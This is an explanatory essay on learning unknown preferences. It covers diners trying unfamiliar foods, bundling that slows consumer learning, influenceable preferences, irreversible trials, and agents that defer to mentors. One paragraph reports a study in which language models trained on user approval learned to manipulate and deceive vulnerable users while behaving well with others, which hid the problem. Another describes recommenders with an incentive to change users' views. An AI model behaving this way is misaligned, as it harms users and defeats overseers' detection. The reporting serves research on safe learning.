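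The remedy depends on designers choosing a good default. The mother's answer was correct here because the designers had decided it would be. If a diner has never eaten celeriac, she would have said without the assistant that she doesn't want any, and an assistant with that default would preserve her pessimism forever. Designers could instead choose a default in which she tastes everything once, but the assistant would then have to predict the results of tastings that may never happen. Armstrong and colleagues add that designers must rigorously define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, because people often discover what they left out of a goal only by watching an agent pursue it.

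### Vegetables that come only as soup

The child in the example influences her own learning. A shop or platform can influence someone else's. In Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it*, a provider decides which goods a consumer meets together, and she works out her fixed tastes from how much she enjoys each bundle. If $x_t$ lists the amounts in the bundle at time $t$ and $\beta$ lists her true values, her enjoyment is

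$$u_t=\alpha+x_t'\beta+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is a baseline she knows and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. She estimates $\beta$ by least squares, the usual method of fitting a regression. After each bundle she revises her estimate $\hat\beta$ by

$$\hat\beta_t=\hat\beta_{t-1}+\frac{W_{t-1}x_t}{1+x_t'W_{t-1}x_t}\,\Delta u_t .$$

The *surprise*, $\Delta u_t$, is how much more she enjoyed the bundle than she expected. The matrix $W$ determines how she divides the surprise among the goods, and it depends on which goods she has eaten together in the past.

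Suppose that leeks and celeriac are each worth 5 a portion to a diner, and $\alpha$ is 0. By chance she got 7 from her first plate of leeks, 3 from her first plate of celeriac, and 10 from a soup with a portion of each. Her estimates are therefore 7 and 3. If the provider now serves only the soup, she expects 10 and on average gets 10, so on average she has no reason to revise either estimate. In general, a bundle of two goods has this effect when her errors cancel out:

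$$x_1(\hat\beta_1-\beta_1)+x_2(\hat\beta_2-\beta_2)=0 .$$

Although the diner eats leeks every day, she goes on overrating them, because she never eats them apart from the celeriac she underrates.

A different recipe can make one of her errors worse. If she uses one portion of leeks and one and a half of celeriac, she expects 11.5 and gets 12.5 on average. She can't tell which vegetable caused the difference, so she raises her estimate of celeriac from 3 to about 3.3 and her estimate of leeks from 7 to about 7.1. Trying a plain portion of celeriac instead would improve both estimates. She would expect 3 and get 5 on average, which would raise celeriac to 3.8 and lower leeks to 6.6, because if celeriac is better than she thought, leeks must have contributed less to the earlier soup.

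The provider can design a soup with no surprise only if it knows the consumer's true tastes better than she does. But it can slow her learning without knowing them, by repeating the combinations she already has most often. After the diner's first two plates, her estimate of each vegetable's value had a variance of $\sigma^2$, the same as the noise. Ten soups would reduce this to $0.52\sigma^2$, and no number of soups could bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$, because she learns only about the total value of the two vegetables from each soup, not the difference between them. Ten plain plates, five of each vegetable, would reduce the variance to $0.17\sigma^2$ with half as much food.

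Della Lena and colleagues prove the general version. They summarise past consumption in a matrix that records how often each good, and each pair of goods, appeared. Among bundles of a fixed size, the one that slows learning most follows this matrix's leading eigenvector, which gives the most weight to goods that the consumer often has together. The bundle that improves her knowledge most in a single step follows the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, the direction in which her diet has varied least. For the diner, this means a soup with more celeriac and less leek. The least explored direction can change after each step, so the provider has to recalculate it. Over a long period, no schedule improves her knowledge more than serving every good alone, equally often.

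They connect this with recommendation systems' tendency to favour what is already popular, which can slow learning even if nobody intends it. A seller may also slow learning deliberately. In their model, a monopolist charges what the consumer thinks a bundle is worth. If future profits matter enough, the monopolist keeps the consumer from discovering that her favourite good is not the best whenever the favourite's apparent profit margin is higher than the best good's true margin. Otherwise, the monopolist profits more by helping her discover the best good.

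These results assume that the consumer takes whatever the provider offers. A diner who could buy celeriac separately could try it without the soup, if she thought a trial worthwhile. Della Lena and colleagues illustrate the model with 680 films, treating actors as goods and box office earnings as enjoyment, but they don't offer this as evidence that anyone learns this way.

### Changing the answers but not the tastes

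People who know their tastes still have to turn them into answers, and how researchers ask the question can affect how they do it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a delivery game in which players lose a point for each move, gain 1 for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the destination. They taught participants the scoring, so that everyone had the same known reward function, and then asked them to compare pairs of short routes.

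Two people with the same reward function can disagree about which of two routes is better. One route may pick up a coin while the other heads straight for the destination without reaching it. Someone who adds up the points earned along each route prefers the first, while someone who judges the quality of the driver's decisions prefers the second. A program built on the wrong assumption about how people answer will infer the wrong reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the program's assumption rather than improve the assumption.

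Showing people each route's score on one of the two measures made their answers fit that measure significantly better, in groups of about 40. Training people to apply a measure also worked, with 10 people in each group. Training in adding up points carried over to a new game, but training in judging decisions did not, possibly because learning both the method and the new game had tired people. With 9 people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards adding up points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how well answers fitted the measure of judging decisions. In a version of the game with random events, one question significantly moved answers towards an unintended measure.

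Answers that fit the assumed model did not always lead to better inferences. People trained to add up points did so, but the program learned a worse reward function from their answers than from untrained people's.

The same difference could mislead an assistant about celeriac. Suppose the diner, with many dinners ahead of her, tries celeriac and finds it is worth only 2. She says carrots if the assistant asks which dinner was better, but she may say celeriac if it asks which decision was better, because the trial was worth risking a worse dinner. An assistant that took the second answer as a report of her taste would serve her more celeriac.

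A system trained to get good answers from people may learn to influence those answers, even if nobody planned it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive vulnerable users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, which made the problem harder to detect.

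### When the preferences themselves can move

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that preferences are fixed. In their model, each action affects both the next situation $s$ and the person's next state of mind $\theta$, with transition probability $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$. The person can value the same action differently in different states of mind.

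In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he values seeing one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he then values each later one at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, showing him three in a row is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the views he holds at each moment, and −300 by his original views. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over time in effect use the first sum, so they have an incentive to change their users.

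A system that looked only one or two steps ahead would have nothing to gain by converting Bob. But it might choose clickbait because it gets more attention today, without accounting for the user's later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find a fault in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system makes her easier to please |
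| The person at the end | Any change that ends in approval is a success |
| The person at the start | She can't outgrow her early views |
| The person as she would have become without the system | It can't help her improve on that course |
| The person at each moment, with no change to how her views develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, with no thought for later | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
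| One state of mind that the designers select | Someone has to justify the selection |
| Every state of mind, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only choice left |

Judging outcomes by a person's starting preferences can even lead the person to lose those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, although by then he would value each further step as a poet at −10.

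If tastes are fixed, the assistant should judge every dinner by the diner's true utility parameters, and the only difficulty is finding out what they are. But Carroll and colleagues' $\theta$ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so a diner who tastes celeriac and changes her mind moves from one state of mind to another, just as Bob does. A rule against altering how her views develop would stop the assistant from offering celeriac. So would a rule that every state of mind must approve, if it took her current estimates at face value, because before the trial she rates celeriac below carrots. Either rule would help protect her from manipulation, but would also keep her from correcting her mistakes about what she likes.

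### Discovery or influence

In two experiments, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned partners at random, overriding some people's choices. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

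The difference also appeared among people who had asked for a human. Those who got an AI instead rated its emotional support as highly as people who wanted an AI had expected to rate it. This looks like discovery, since they had underrated the AI and trying it corrected them. But people who had asked for an AI and got a human also shifted their preferences towards the kind of partner they had just met, so familiarity may explain part of the effect.

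Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI to run a 28-day study of 981 people. Daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Learning that an AI is a good listener could explain the move towards AI. The move away from humans is harder to explain as learning, unless people regard AI and humans as substitutes, because it is unclear what talking to an AI taught them about humans.

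Some influence on what people say they value fades quickly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 adults gave advice on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed text written by an AI. On a questionnaire immediately afterwards, the weight that those who had chatted gave to personal interests relative to social ones was 0.31 to 0.43 points higher than the readers'. By the next task the difference had almost disappeared. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values active during a judgement from a person's stable ordering of values, and a shift this brief is compatible with fixed preferences.

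A smaller study found longer-lasting effects from deliberate persuasion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out drift as the explanation.

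How long a change lasts doesn't show whether an assistant should respect it, because a good argument and a manipulative one can both have lasting effects. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes people who considered fewer features of moral dilemmas in later sessions. A system should follow their later answers if they had reached a settled view, but their earlier answers may be the better guide if they had stopped weighing all the information.

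An assistant that always trusted the earlier answers would cause a different problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants that closely match people's past preferences could anchor them to old values and slow social change.

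## Trials that cannot be undone, and learning by asking

In most of the examples so far, a disappointing trial spoiled one dinner, and the diner went back to carrots the next day. But some trials do lasting harm. A first taste can kill someone with an undiagnosed allergy, and a person who sells her house to try living abroad may never be able to buy it back. The proof that information can't have negative value assumed that the safe option remains available after the trial, so it doesn't cover these cases.

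Suppose the unfamiliar fruit has a probability $p$ of being poisonous, and a shopper who eats a poisonous one gets nothing in that round or any later one. At a discount factor of 0.9, bread for ever is worth 650 and trying a fruit that is certainly harmless is worth 660. She should therefore try the fruit only if $660(1-p)$ exceeds 650, which means that $p$ must be below about 1.5 per cent. The original trial lost the shopper 17 only once, so a patient enough shopper would always accept it to gain 3 in every later round. With poison, a more patient shopper can accept a higher risk, but never one above 3/68, or about 4.4 per cent, because she could lose the payoff from every later round.

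Under UCB1 she would eat it anyway, because UCB1 starts by trying every option once. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows with a simple example why no rule can be safe without further assumptions. One action gives a reward of 1 per round, and the other leads to a *trap*, a state that gives no reward ever again. The learner doesn't know which action is which. Whatever rule it uses for its first move, in at least one of the two possible arrangements it enters the trap at least half the time, and it then gets 1 less in every later round than the other action would have given.

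Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the learner periodically starts over. Others measure regret from the learner's current state, so that a learner in a trap has no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### An agent that has to try everything

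Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment $\nu$, with probability 1,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 .$$

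Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most it could expect. This condition is weak because both values are measured from the agent's current situation. An agent stuck in a trap satisfies it, since nothing it could do there would increase its expected reward.

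The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches 1. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or ends up unable to do anything that could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer harm itself.

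The proof first shows that the agent must try everything over and over. Suppose it would eat ten strange mushrooms and then stop. Some computable environment is identical to the true one up to that point, but gives the maximum reward for ever after the eleventh mushroom. The agent couldn't tell the two environments apart, so it would refuse the eleventh mushroom in both, and in the second it would always fall short of the best possible value. An agent that becomes optimal in every environment must therefore eat the eleventh mushroom, and by the same argument the twelfth. If each mushroom has a 1 per cent chance of killing it, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand.

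The assumption about heaven matters because an agent that already gets close to the maximum reward has no reason to look for more. But the three main agents known to be asymptotically optimal, one of which uses Thompson sampling, explore this way even without the assumption. A weaker version of the theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

A learner can avoid this result if it does not have to succeed in every environment. Cohen and colleagues describe a learner with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with an even chance that this step never comes. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the second action still gives nothing at step 100, the probability that it ever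 will give a reward drops below 1 per cent. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.455, so the learner stops trying. It may therefore miss rewards that begin at step 150. Such incomplete learning is a loss, as earlier sections described, but it also protects the learner where trials can be fatal.

### Handing over the uncertain moves

At each step, Kosoy's learner either acts or delegates the move to an *advisor*, who acts in its place while the learner watches. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, and that in every situation the advisor takes the best long-term action with at least some fixed probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise the advisor may pick any safe action, even at random.

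The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. It chooses plans by Thompson sampling, but keeps to each plan for a while before sampling again. Before each move, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes make that move under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the move must be safe, because the advisor makes only safe moves. Otherwise, the learner delegates the move to the advisor. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, with a small risk of dropping the true one.

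The number of rounds that matter to the learner is roughly $H = 1/(1-\delta)$. Kosoy proves that total regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $H^{1/4}$. If $H$ is 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by constants that grow with the number of hypotheses. The learner can do much better than its advisor. For example, a cook who serves harmless dishes at random shows the learner which dishes are harmless, and the learner can then work out for itself which is best.

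Cohen and colleagues built an agent called Mentee that doesn't need a finite list. It assigns probabilities to all computable environments and to a range of policies its *mentor* might follow. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Since it has only a finite amount to learn, its probability of deferring falls to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor.

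Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps and collected more reward than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee is safe only when it explores, because it can still misjudge a situation and destroy itself when it acts on its own estimates.

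### Treating anything new as a possible disaster

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make an agent cautious about its own moves as well. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a share $\beta$ of the total. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu .$$

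The agent decides whether to defer to the mentor by drawing one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. It defers if the mentor's policy, under those models, would do better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. It also defers if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

The performance guarantee assumes very little about the mentor, only that the mentor's true policy is among those the agent considers possible. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. The safety guarantee covers any event $E$ that has never happened, provided that the agent's models are rich enough to detect it. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at most

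$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of a particular model. In this model the world behaves exactly as it really does until $E$ happens, and pays nothing ever after.

Until $E$ happens, this model predicts the agent's experience as well as the true model does, so no evidence can distinguish them. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps considering this model, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The earlier agent ate mushrooms because it couldn't rule out that the next one led to a heaven, while this agent avoids them because it can't rule out a hell. The designers don't have to say which events are bad, or even be able to describe them.

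The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If the prior probability of the model is one in 100,000, $\beta$ must be at least 0.9999995 to keep the risk below 5 per cent. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help, because the evidence would rule out many false models and so raise the probability of those that remain. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there. Cohen and Hutter also say that the agent is practical to compute only when its models are very simple.

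### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does give rates. In its model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds. The aim is for the agent's overall probability to approach the mentor's as $T$ grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

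They prove that this is impossible in general, even with a perfect mentor. Imagine a dial that shows a random position in each round, with its range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help to identify it in the others. The wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times gets help in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

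Their positive result needs two assumptions. The first is *local generalization*, which means that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for some constant $L$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The dial satisfies this condition, so the condition is not enough by itself. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class simple enough to learn from examples in a setting where mistakes are harmless.

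The agent predicts the mentor's action with a standard learning algorithm. It then checks whether the mentor has ever recommended that action in a similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm makes wrong predictions rare, and the check keeps the risk from each wrong prediction small. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over all $T$ rounds shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$.

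That paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change what it faces next. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it can, under similar assumptions. They measure regret against the mentor starting from the same place as the agent, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor avoids adds to its regret in every later round. Regret and the number of requests for help both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, that means about 32,000 requests in a million rounds when one number describes a situation, and about 530,000 when ten do.

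Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs so many requests partly because it learns only by asking, and they expect that starting it with recorded examples would help. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which no existing method provides.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

People can also judge behaviour that hasn't happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that first learns a simulator from recorded behaviour. It then generates short episodes in the simulator, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from the labels, and the agent acts in the real world only once the person is satisfied with what the model has learned.

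ReQueST looks for four kinds of episode: those on which several reward models disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything the person has already labelled. Episodes with high predicted reward expose options the model overrates. Reddy and colleagues include those with low predicted reward mainly to collect examples of danger, but these could also counter the hot stove effect, because the person sees some of the options the model rates lowest and can correct it if it is wrong.

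The main safety test of ReQueST was a simple navigation task in which the agent started far from a trap during training and close to it during the test. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. Two other methods used labels only for behaviour in the training environment. They learned about none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The "users" were programs that labelled steps according to a known reward function, so these results don't show how well real people would answer.

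*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with real people and a more realistic simulated world, where an agent collects apples without falling off an edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world to provide data for the simulator, and judging imagined episodes took another 10 hours. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, and training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. Nearly all of those falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. Leaving their unsafe episodes out of the data made no significant difference to the agent's safety, so the simulator could be trained without recordings of accidents, though collecting the data still required people who already knew how to move around without falling.

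ReQueST keeps the person waiting while it searches for each new batch of questions. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, instead have a person drive a simulated car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, including crashes. The person then compares pairs of clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. In tests with real users, this method needed much less computation, and using the reasons could make the agent safer, though it sometimes did worse on the task or on other kinds of safety.

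The reasons change the strength of each comparison. An ordinary preference might have a strength of 0.75 and one based on safety a strength of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a strength of 0.75 fits best when the two clips' total rewards differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, while a strength of 1 pushes the difference as high as training allows.

A person who judges imagined behaviour may also reward the simulator's mistakes. *RENEW* (2026) describes a maze in which a faulty simulator lets the agent pass through walls. Someone asked which path is better may choose the one through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner. *RENEW* proposes asking people which path is physically plausible and using their answers to correct the simulator.

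### Whether people can answer

People know they would dislike a car crash without having been in one. They know less about whether they would like a food they have never eaten, and a picture of celeriac doesn't show how it tastes. In an experiment published in 1992, Kahneman and Snell had people predict how their liking for a food, such as plain yogurt or ice cream, would change as they ate it on several successive days. The predictions had little or no correlation with the actual changes, even though the people had already tasted the food.

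Errors in prediction can also be systematic. In 1995, George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler asked people to imagine owning a mug and predict what price they would sell it for. Once they received the mug, they asked for more than they had predicted. Wilson and Gilbert's review found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them. A diner who overestimates how much a bad dish would upset her has one more reason to avoid a trial.

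Suppose 40 per cent of the diners who would love celeriac predict that they would, and 20 per cent of the other diners wrongly predict the same. If the diner predicts that she would love it, the probability that she would rises from 30 to 46 per cent, and celeriac becomes the better choice for tonight. If she predicts that she wouldn't, the probability falls only to 24 per cent. A trial would then lose about 1.05 tonight and gain about 1.2 at each later dinner, so it may still be worthwhile even if only one more dinner follows. Asking her repeatedly would average out careless slips, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken forecast, because she will have learned nothing new between questions and will probably give the same answer.

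An assistant can instead ask whether something is dangerous and use a trial to learn about taste. Suppose the unfamiliar fruit has a 2 per cent chance of being poisonous, which is too risky for the shopper with a discount factor of 0.9. If a botanist can tell her for certain whether it is poisonous, she can try it if it is harmless and keep to bread otherwise. Her expected value is then 0.98 × 660 + 0.02 × 650 = 659.8, compared with 650 from bread alone, so the botanist's answer is worth 9.8 to her even though it doesn't tell her whether she would like the fruit.

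### Helpers who have never tried it

The botanist knows which fruits are poisonous. A mentor who avoids a fruit may know it is dangerous or may never have tried it, and an agent watching the mentor can't tell which.

Kosoy's guarantee requires the advisor to sometimes take the best action in every situation, so it fails if the advisor never does. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee still holds, but the agent may repeat the mentor's mistake. They prove that as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never does anything that the mentor would never do, as long as its models can detect such actions. This applies to harmless new actions as well as dangerous ones, so if the mentor never serves celeriac, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly won't either. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, and their agent never sees its own rewards. If the mentor always serves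 carrots, the agent can do the same forever with no regret by that measure, even if the diner would have enjoyed celeriac twice as much.

People's advice can reflect the same untested pessimism, like the false warnings in Fazio and colleagues' bean game, and asking more people can make the mistake worse. Suppose three friends tell the assistant that the diner wouldn't like celeriac. If all three have eaten it, judge independently and are right about her taste four times in five, the probability that she would love it falls from 30 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If none has eaten it and they are only repeating its reputation, the probability should stay close to 30 per cent. Before counting their opinions, the assistant should ask each friend whether they have tasted celeriac.
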